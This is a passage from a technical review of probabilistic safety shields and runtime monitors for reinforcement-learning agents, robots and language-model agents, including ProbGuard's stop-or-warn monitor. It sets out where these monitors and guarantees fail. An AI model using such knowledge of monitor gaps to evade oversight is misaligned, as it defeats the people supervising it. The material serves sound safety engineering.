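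Without a budget for the whole run, the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer, as it did for Safe-visor's cars. The guarantee in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) weakens in this way because, for a run of H steps, it is a one-step probability of safety raised to the power H.

### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than the tolerance requires. In the five-state example, it blocks the harmful action on both sides, although allowing it on one side would still meet the limit. Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that cannot be made more permissive without becoming unsafe. They call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield leaves all the same policies unchanged and at least one more.

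The five-state model has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number p between 0 and 1, there is one that allows the agent to take the harmful action with a probability of up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The highest total probability of violation is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, which is exactly the limit. With p = 1, the shield allows the harmful action on the left only. With p = 0.5, it allows the harmful action with a probability of up to 0.5 on either side.

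Each of these shields allows policies that the others block, so none is more permissive than the others. The choice between them depends on the task. If the risk on the left saved an hour and the risk on the right saved a minute, p = 1 would be the obvious choice, but the safety specification does not include these time savings.

Heck and colleagues prove that every model has a saturated shield, but their proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't provide a way to compute one. Of the two earlier designs, the optimistic shield allows a choice if at least one saturated shield allows it, which is why its permissions can be incompatible with one another. The pessimistic shield allows only the choices that every saturated shield allows.

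### Building a shield from an agent's behaviour

Heck and colleagues do not compute a complete saturated shield. They build a safe one that covers the behaviour of a particular agent, using a log of its choices. Each entry contains the history up to some point and the choice the agent made there. The construction starts with the classical shield and goes through the log in order:

1. The software adds the next entry to the list of permitted choices, along with the earlier choices that led to it.
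2. It computes the highest violation probability that any policy could reach by using the permitted choices and otherwise acting as safely as possible.
3. If this worst case is at most η, the entry stays on the list. If not, the software removes it.

The calculation in step 2 is a backward recursion like the one for minimum risk, but it takes the maximum over the permitted choices.

Suppose the log for the five-state model lists the harmful action on the left and then the harmful action on the right. With only the first entry, the worst-case probability of violation is 0.5, and the software keeps the entry. Adding the second raises the worst case to 1, so the software rejects the second entry. If the log had been in the opposite order, the shield would have allowed the action on the right instead of the one on the left.

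The finished shield makes the same decision on every entry in the log as some saturated shield would. The order of the entries still matters, because an unimportant early risk can use up tolerance that a valuable one needs later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log through another shield first. A designer could also sort the entries by their value to the task, which would supply some of the information that the safety specification lacks.

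The guarantee holds for every agent, including one that did not produce the log. However, a retrained network may follow histories that are not in the log, and after those histories the shield permits only the safest actions. Retraining can therefore lower the acceptance rate even when the new network is safer than the old one.

### Why the shield must not change during an episode

The software can also build the list while the agent is running, without a log. The obvious method is unsafe as a whole, even though every shield it produces is safe. It tests each new choice as the agent proposes it and allows the choice at once if the enlarged shield is still safe.

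The five-state model shows why. In one run, the plant goes left and the agent proposes the harmful action. Adding that action to the classical shield gives a worst-case violation probability of 0.5, so the software permits it. In another run from the same starting point, the plant goes right. The list does not contain the harmful action on the left, because the plant did not go there in this run, so adding the harmful action on the right also gives 0.5 and the software permits it. The agent therefore causes a violation on both sides, and the total probability of violation is 1.

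The software has applied the same tolerance to whichever side came up by chance. To prevent this, Heck and colleagues keep the shield fixed during each episode and add the new choices only after it ends. In the first episode, the shield blocks the harmful action on the left and records it. From the next episode on, it allows that action, which leaves no tolerance for the harmful action on the right.

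The limit applies to each episode separately. An agent that trains for 20,000 episodes with η = 0.05 could cause up to 1,000 violations on average without breaking the guarantee. A limit acceptable for one delivery flight may be far too high for an agent learning to make deliveries on a real aircraft.

### Results in four models

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in simulation on four models:

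- **Corridor:** a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, with 15 states.
- **Power management:** a device that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, with 797 states.
- **Small drone:** a delivery task on a 13 × 8 grid with obstacles and a zone where other drones fly, with 1,859 states.
- **Large drone:** a similar task on a 21 × 15 grid, with about 87,000 states.

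They used three agents in each model. The greedy agent maximised reward and ignored safety, the timid agent had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent chose among the available actions with equal probability. They tested each combination of model and agent with three limits, for a total of 36 tests.

The table shows some of the results for the greedy agent. Each shield's cell gives the violation probability followed by the acceptance rate. The additive δ-shield is a variant that allows an action if it raises the minimum risk by no more than a fixed amount. The offline shield comes from a log of a million steps, and the online shield grows between episodes.

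| Model and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% | 0.100; 20.2% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 83.9% | 0.050; 84.8% |
| Small drone, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Large drone, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% |

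In power management, the additive δ-shield accepted every action and left the violation probability at 0.479, nearly ten times the limit. As in the smaller three-step example, no single action added enough risk to fail the check, but together they added almost 0.48. With the additive δ-shield, the violation probability exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 tests.

The δ-shield did well in some of the other cases. In the large drone model at a limit of 0.2, it accepted 91.5% of the greedy agent's actions and stayed within the limit, while the offline shield accepted 74.3%. A designer who can compute a finished agent's violation probability could reasonably use the δ-shield in such a case. But the result holds only for that agent, and a different one could exceed the limit with the same shield.

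The original δ-shield, which multiplies instead of adding, behaved exactly like the classical shield because the minimum risk at the start was zero in every model. The pessimistic shield was also about as restrictive as the classical one. The optimistic shield accepted all the random agent's actions in the corridor, and the agent fell into the pit in about 73% of episodes at a limit of 0.05.

The online shield's improvement in power management is smaller than the table suggests. Its figure of 0.047 comes from simulated episodes of 50 steps, whereas 0.479 appears to cover runs of any length. A fairer baseline is about 0.165, the violation rate in 50-step episodes under the optimistic shield, which accepted every action of the greedy agent in this model. The offline figure of 0.050 can be compared with 0.479 because Heck and colleagues calculated both from the model in the same way.

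### How much permissiveness the new shields gain

The online and offline shields stayed within the limit in all 36 tests, allowing for rounding. Their gain in permissiveness varied between tests. The online shield's acceptance rate was at least five percentage points higher than the classical shield's in 13 tests, and in the other 23 the difference was smaller or slightly negative. Heck and colleagues describe the online shields as "significantly more permissive than the alternatives". That description fits the greedy agent's results at the looser limits much better than the random agent's results in the drone models.

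This is probably because the list contains complete histories. A greedy agent tends to repeat the same routes, so its past episodes cover much of what it will do next. A random agent in a large model rarely repeats a history, and the shield falls back on the safest actions as soon as a new one occurs.

This also affects agents that need no shield. The timid agent in the small drone model had a violation probability of 0.014 without a shield. At limits of 0.05 and 0.2, the ideal shield would never have interfered, but the offline shield accepted only 85.5% of the agent's actions.

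Heck and colleagues also tried memoryless shields, which permit or block a choice according to the current state alone, so one log entry covers every history that ends in that state. In power management with the random agent and a limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield accepted every action, while the offline shield accepted 84.1%. In the small drone model with the greedy agent and the same limit, the memoryless shield accepted 23.9% and the offline shield 65.6%. A memoryless permission applies every time the plant returns to the state, so the worst-case probability of violation rises much faster. Trying both seems sensible, since both are safe.

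A shield that accepts 84% of actions might still block the one move required for every delivery. The published tables omit the agents' rewards under each shield, so they don't show how much the extra permissiveness helped with the tasks.

### Speed, memory and the known model

The checks are fast enough for many control loops. On one processor core, including the simulator's work, the online shield handled about 700 to 1,800 choices per second, and the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900. Computing the minimum risks beforehand took less than a second for each model. The optimistic and pessimistic shields also need little computation per step because they only keep a running total.

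Long episodes slow the online shield because each choice comes with a longer history. In the small drone model, its speed fell from about 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes to about 300 with 200-step episodes. A motor run of 21,000 steps would be far longer than any episode in these tests. The histories also take up memory, and the online and offline shields needed up to about 430 megabytes, compared with about 10 for the classical shield.

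The offline shield needed a manageable amount of data in these models. At a limit of 0.2, it came close to its final acceptance rate after about 40,000 steps in most cases, but it needed more for the greedy agent in the small drone model.

All the guarantees require a model whose probabilities are exactly right. In the three-step example, a safe shield allows one risky action because the calculated total is 0.19. If the true chance of a violation were 0.12 at each risky step instead of 0.1, the total would be 1 − 0.88² = 0.2256, which exceeds the limit of 0.2 even though the shield's calculations contained no mistake. Saturated shields are especially exposed to such errors because they are designed to use the whole tolerance and leave no margin.

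Heck and colleagues expect the method can work with a reduced model that keeps only the features relevant to safety, like the Pac-Man shield's model, which left out the dots. They add that a model learned from data could also support a provable limit if its developers can guarantee how accurate it is.

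## Advisors estimated from data, in robots and language-model agents

The guarantees for the DC motor and the saturated shields assume that engineers know the transition probabilities. For many robots, and for language-model agents, engineers have only records of past behaviour. An advisor built from these records minimises the estimated risk, and this minimisation tends to make the estimate too low.

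Suppose that ten actions each have a true violation probability of 0.05, and that the records contain 20 trials of each. The chance that a given action shows no violations is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 0.99. An advisor that treats the observed violation rates as exact would therefore almost always report a minimum risk of zero, when the true minimum is 0.05.

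### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval Markov decision process specifies a range for each transition probability. The advisor assumes the least favourable values within these ranges, so it rates an action with few trials as risky until more data indicate a lower risk.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to lie from the true probability. After N trials of an action in a state, each range extends this far on either side of the estimate:

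half-width = √( ln(2/d) / 2N ).

Here d is the accepted chance that any one range misses the true value. To make all the ranges correct at once with 90% confidence, the software divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the model's transitions, so with 100 transitions, d = 0.001. The table shows how the range narrows for an action that led to a violation in 5% of its trials.

| Trials | Half-width | Range for the violation probability | Passes a limit of 0.1? |
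|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0 to 0.245 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0 to 0.112 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.031 to 0.069 | yes |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.044 to 0.056 | yes |

The observed share is the same in every row, but the action passes only after about 1,500 trials. Halving the width of a range takes four times as much data.

When an action has several possible next states, their probabilities must add up to 1. In the worst case, every next state gets its lowest probability, and the remaining probability goes to the most dangerous states first.

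| Next state | Risk from there | Estimated probability | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sheltered | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| exposed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| critical | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

The estimates give a risk of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07, and the worst case gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.12. The recursion for minimum risk then uses the worst-case figure instead of the exact one.

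### What the confidence level covers

Galesloot and colleagues' shield allows an action if its worst-case violation probability is below a limit. They prove that, with 90% confidence, every allowed action also meets the limit in the real environment, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like other step-by-step checks, the shield does not cap the total risk of a run.

With a limit of 0.01, an allowed action has a risk of at most 0.01 if the ranges are right, but there is a 0.1 chance that they are wrong, in which case nothing limits the risk. The guarantee's overall bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and most of it comes from the 90% confidence level. Raising that level to 99.9% makes each range only 27% wider in the model with 100 transitions.

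The proof requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer leaves out a hazard, the model gives it a probability of zero however much data it receives. The software also slightly weakens the stated confidence by centring each range on an estimate shifted towards equal probabilities for all next states, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. The difference is small once an action has been tried many times.

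The proof also assumes that at least one action passes in every state, which is unlikely when data are scarce. If none passes, the shield allows the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe, and the proof no longer guarantees the limit. The largest benchmark, a simplified Pac-Man game, has about 118,000 states with four actions each and a limit of 0.01. Dividing the 0.1 among so many transitions makes d tiny. An action that could lead straight into a ghost would need about 80,000 trials in the same state to pass, so the shield probably relies on the fallback rule most of the time near the ghosts.

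### Shielding a policy learned from old records

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield in offline reinforcement learning, where the software learns a policy only from a fixed set of records. The algorithms start from the policy that produced the records, called the baseline. One of the algorithms changes the baseline's choices only for actions tried more than three or seven times, depending on the benchmark. The shielded version also removes every action that fails the safety test, including those the baseline took.

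The benchmarks were a boat that drifts near a waterfall, a slippery frozen lake with holes, the Pac-Man maze, and randomly generated problems with 50 states. The team repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward over all runs and over the ten worst. With small datasets, the shielded methods did better on both measures. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average reward than the full set of unshielded runs, for every size of dataset.

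On the frozen lake, with small datasets, the shielded policies never reached the goal but avoided the holes. The unshielded policies also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well.

These results are weaker evidence about safety than about reward. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from whether the average reward is negative, since only unsafe states have negative rewards. But the average can be positive even if a policy occasionally violates the specification. Counting violations would have shown whether the policies met their limits. More data could also make the shielded baseline worse. As the ranges narrowed, the shield's fixed limit allowed more actions, including some that it had correctly blocked before.

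### Learning the shield during training

An agent that is still exploring could collect the missing data itself, but a cautious shield may prevent this. The shield blocks an untried action because the action's range is wide, and the range stays wide because the agent never gets to try it.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues recompute the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes as the agent gathers experience. They compare two kinds of shield, which treat the estimated range of an action's risk differently. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. They also compare ranges computed from Hoeffding's inequality with ranges that start from a prior guess and narrow faster. Both converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data,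 but only Hoeffding's carry a guarantee for a finite amount. The default settings use the faster ranges, so the main results have no stated confidence level.

The agent chooses 5% of its actions at random from all available actions, including those the shield would block, so that it keeps learning. In an episode of 20 steps, the chance of at least one random choice is 64%. The method therefore cannot guarantee safe training, which is one of its aims. With exploration restricted to actions the shield allows, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

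In one environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that may drag it in. Without a shield, the agent's final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the learned shield, it crashed in about 4%, close to the 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The agent earned less than half as much reward with the learned shield as with that ideal shield, so not knowing the true probabilities mainly reduced performance.

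Results were worse in the aircraft environment, where the agent must keep its distance from another plane. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit for each action was 5%. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and repeated trials narrowed the ranges estimated for it. Better routes still had wide ranges, and because the robust shield assumes the worst case within each range, it kept the agent on the route it knew. This assumption protects against bad luck in the data, but it can also keep an agent from safer options that it has tried less often.

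The horizon mattered as much as the quality of the estimates. The table gives the final policy's reward and the share of its episodes that were unsafe. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57; 40.1% | 19.36; 13.2% |
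| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12; 0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the dangerous road. If the risk were the same at every step, a total of 40.1% over 100 steps would exceed 5% within 11 steps, so most of the danger presumably lies near the end of the road. More data could not have corrected the error, because the shield never calculated risk that far ahead.

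### Hamilton-Jacobi values for robots

Counting transitions works only if the same states recur. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so engineers train a neural network to predict how safe states missing from the records are. Many such networks estimate a Hamilton-Jacobi value.

The calculation starts from a margin l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative during a collision. The Hamilton-Jacobi value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. If a car is 10 metres from a wall and needs 7 metres to stop, the value is 3 metres. If it needs 12 metres, the value is −2 metres and a crash is unavoidable. States with positive values form a recovery region like those in Simplex.

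The value is a distance, not a probability, so two states with a value of 3 metres can have very different chances of collision if the road is icy in only one of them.

For a plant without random disturbances, the value satisfies

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) },

because the smallest future margin is either the present one or the smallest from the next state onwards. A network learns an approximation Q(x,u), the value of taking action u in state x. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, train it towards the following target after every recorded step:

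target = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min { l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′) },

with γ = 0.98. If the present margin is 2 and the best value at the next state is 0.5, the target is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.53. If the network had predicted 0.80, training would lower that prediction.

The advisor's action is the one with the highest Q. A common rule is to accept the primary controller's proposal if its Q is above a fixed threshold and apply the advisor's action otherwise. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses this rule for the speed commands of a walking robot. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a smoother option, in which the filter avoids sudden jumps between controllers by changing the proposal only as much as necessary.

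### A threshold that follows the network's errors

A fixed threshold assumes that the network is equally reliable everywhere, but it is usually least reliable in situations that were rare in training. Huriot and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold while the robot runs. Their method uses adaptive conformal inference, which sets a safety allowance from the record of past prediction errors:

1. After each step, the software computes the target from the new observation and records by how much the network overestimated it.
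2. It chooses an allowance q large enough to cover a set share of the overestimates so far, at first 80%.
3. It accepts the next proposal only if Q is at least q + γε + (1 − γ) · l(x), where ε is the smallest value the designer wants to keep.

With q = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 2, the threshold is 0.3 + 0.098 + 0.04 = 0.438. A proposal with Q = 0.4 fails, although it would pass a fixed threshold of 0.1.

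The share in the second step also changes. Each time an overestimate exceeds the allowance, the software counts an error and raises the share by four percentage points. It lowers the share by one point after each step without an error. Four correct steps cancel one error, which keeps the long-run error rate near 20%. After many errors, the allowance becomes infinite and the advisor takes over.

The tests used two simulated cars that steer by camera images. The first drives past two obstacles to a goal, in runs of about 600 steps. The second, from the CarGoal benchmark, faces random obstacles in runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe when the network's value is too low.

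| Test | Measure per run | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car, as in training | unsafe steps | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| First car, random changes to speed and steering | unsafe steps | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | unsafe steps | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |
| CarGoal | goals reached | 5.92 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The adaptive threshold had the fewest unsafe steps in every test, and in CarGoal it reached about as many goals as the fixed one. But both filters reduced the number of goals reached there by about 80%, so neither left the car very useful. The network under test also supplied the safety measure, so collision counts would have been stronger evidence, but Huriot and colleagues do not report them.

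### An error rate is not a violation probability

Huriot and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate is at most a rate the designer chooses, such as 20%. This bound differs from a tolerated violation probability η.

The bound limits an average over time, which can be low even when every run contains a violation. For example, a robot that collides exactly once in every run of 1,000 steps has a collision rate of 0.001 per step, but its probability of a violation during a run is 1. The bound is also looser over short runs. With the settings used in the tests, the proof allows the average error rate after T steps to exceed 20% by up to 17/T, which is about 3 percentage points after 600 steps. After 20 steps, the bound is above 100% and therefore provides no guarantee.

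An error is a wrong prediction and may have nothing to do with a collision. The network itself supplies part of the target, so the method mostly checks whether successive predictions agree. For example, a network that always outputs the present distance to the nearest obstacle, ignoring the car's speed, would never overestimate by more than the distance covered in one step. The allowance would usually stay small, and the filter would let the car come too close to turn away.

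The average also includes steps under the advisor's control, so it does not support Huriot and colleagues' claim that at least 80% of the task controller's own steps will satisfy the safety constraint in the long run. In CarGoal, the task controller was in control for about 576 of the 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted errors occurred then, more than a third of the task controller's steps would be wrong.

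Huriot and colleagues call their result a "soft safety guarantee" and say it does not certify the advisor, which is only the safest policy the network has found. Their method is useful for deciding when to stop trusting the task controller, but it cannot replace a bound on the risk of a run.

Such a bound requires tests of complete runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) adjusts the switching threshold on one set of data, then checks the finished system with the new threshold, because changing the threshold changes which states the robot reaches. For example, if 300 independent test runs contain no violation, the violation probability per run is below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds only while the robot works in the same conditions as in the tests.

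### Switching too early and switching too late

A learned controller may look dangerous while it is correcting a problem. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes a spacecraft controller that identifies during flight which actuator has failed and how. If an actuator starts to push in the opposite direction, the controller has to observe the wrong motion before it can compensate. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of such faults, whereas a conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none.

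Shojaei found that a latched shield, which puts the spacecraft into a safe hold and keeps it there, can suppress even a capable controller, because it reacts to temporary wrong motion during a recovery and cuts the recovery short. Shojaei added a recovery deadline so that the controller has time to adapt before the shield intervenes. With the deadline, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases where the controller failed to recover.

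Shojaei sets the deadline by split conformal prediction, which takes a limit from a sorted list of past results. Suppose engineers record 99 successful recoveries and want a deadline that at most 5% of future ones will miss. They choose the 95th shortest time, because the method sets the rank at 95% of 99 + 1. If that time is 40 seconds, the shield waits 40 seconds before it treats the recovery as failed.

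This calculation limits premature switches but not harm during the wait. Moving wrongly for 40 seconds is often safe for a spacecraft in open space but not for a car beside a pedestrian. The deadline also assumes that new faults will resemble those in the records. For faults outside the range used in training, the controller's success rate was only 57% to 67% even after retraining, and past recovery times would be a poor guide to how long recovery takes.

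An advisor can also wait too long to intervene, and how long it can wait depends on the backup. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a robot policy that handles objects, and looked for saved points from which the robot could still have succeeded with a probability of at least 0.5. If the same policy continued, 14 of the runs had such a point. With a scripted recovery routine, 33 did, and the last such point typically came later. An alarm at step 50 of a run might therefore come too late for a robot that can only continue, but in time for one with a recovery routine. In 32 of the 66 runs, neither option reached a probability of 0.5 at any saved point, so even a perfect alarm would not have helped.

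*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) optimises when to switch to the backup. Its objective weighs how well the robot can recover, how much switching improves on carrying on, and how abrupt the handover would be. A supervisor with a fixed threshold switches whenever the state looks dangerous, even if the backup offers no improvement.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal and carries it out with software tools or a robot. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) estimates from recorded runs how likely such an agent is to reach an unsafe state.

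An agent's full state includes its instructions, its past messages and everything around it. ProbGuard reduces this to a few yes-or-no facts that experts consider relevant to safety. In a kitchen, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the room, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. These three facts give at most eight states, and the unsafe one is where the stove is on and the agent has been away for more than ten minutes.

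The software estimates transition probabilities by counting how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times, for a probability of 16.85%. The household version adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition, so that events missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. This noticeably changes the estimates when data are scarce. If a state has 30 recorded visits and four possible next states, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. Over ten visits to that state, the estimated chance of the transition happening at least once would be about 26%.

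The resulting model is a Markov chain, which, unlike a Markov decision process, has no actions to choose from. It predicts where the agent will end up if the agent behaves as usual. ProbGuard can therefore work as a supervisor, but it cannot compute the safest action, because the model does not separate what the agent does from what the environment does. The probabilities also become outdated when developers change the language model, whereas a model of the plant alone, like the DC motor's, would still be valid.

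### Stopping the agent or warning it

ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated violation probability exceeds a threshold. In one case, an agent planned to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the estimate was 0.14 against a threshold of 0.1. ProbGuard added a warning to the agent's instructions, stating the safety rule, the current state and the transition that caused the alarm. The language model then chose its next action freely. The alternative is to end the task at the first alarm.

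Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They estimated the probabilities from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | Violation probability that triggers it | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.3 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
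| stop | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the lowest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four-fifths of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. Warnings prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved most of the completed tasks. Warnings look like the better choice for an agent that tidies a room, but they are a poor one where a single violation is unacceptable, because one run in seven was still unsafe.

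The same software monitored a simulated self-driving car controlled by neural networks and hand-written rules instead of a language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that it detected the violations in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds in advance. The longest warnings came at a threshold of 0.3, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The false-alarm rate fell to 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and to zero at 0.7. At 0.7, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but three of the seven came less than a second before the violation, one of them only 0.01 seconds before. Since a risk estimate takes about 0.1 seconds to compute, that warning would have arrived after the violation.

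Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that, for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the driving models need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs and the household models need 530 to about 100,000. They used 30 in both tests, so the estimates have no such guarantee. Even with enough runs, an estimate of 0.14 could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24, which could be above or below a threshold of 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If the agent behaves differently after a misleading instruction and no fact records the instruction, more runs of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

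### Whether the fallback is safe

Unlike Safe-visor's advisor, ProbGuard's fallbacks have no computed risk in each state, and unlike a Simplex backup, they have no verified recovery region. If the fallback is a warning, control returns to the language model whose behaviour caused the alarm, and the model may misinterpret the warning or fail to act on it.

Whether stopping is safer depends on the state the agent leaves behind. If the software halts a household robot on the porch while the stove is on, the ten minutes still run out. Test results could miss this danger, because a run that ends at the alarm may not record what happens afterwards. In their example, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list better responses: returning to the kitchen, switching the stove off remotely or asking a person for help. Each requires a specific action that works in that state.

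In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply control theory to the safety of language-model agents. They argue that safety requires preventing later hazards as well as blocking harmful content. Refusing halfway through a task can itself cause damage, for example if a software agent has deleted the old copy of a file but not yet saved the new one.

A designer could include the fallback in the estimate by recording what happens after the agent stops, undoes its last step or calls a person in each kind of state. With actions in the model, the software could compute a minimum risk and recommend the safest response instead of only predicting trouble. This would take many more runs, since every response needs its own trials in every state. A simulator could supply most of them, but the results would depend on how closely the simulated people and tools behave like real ones.
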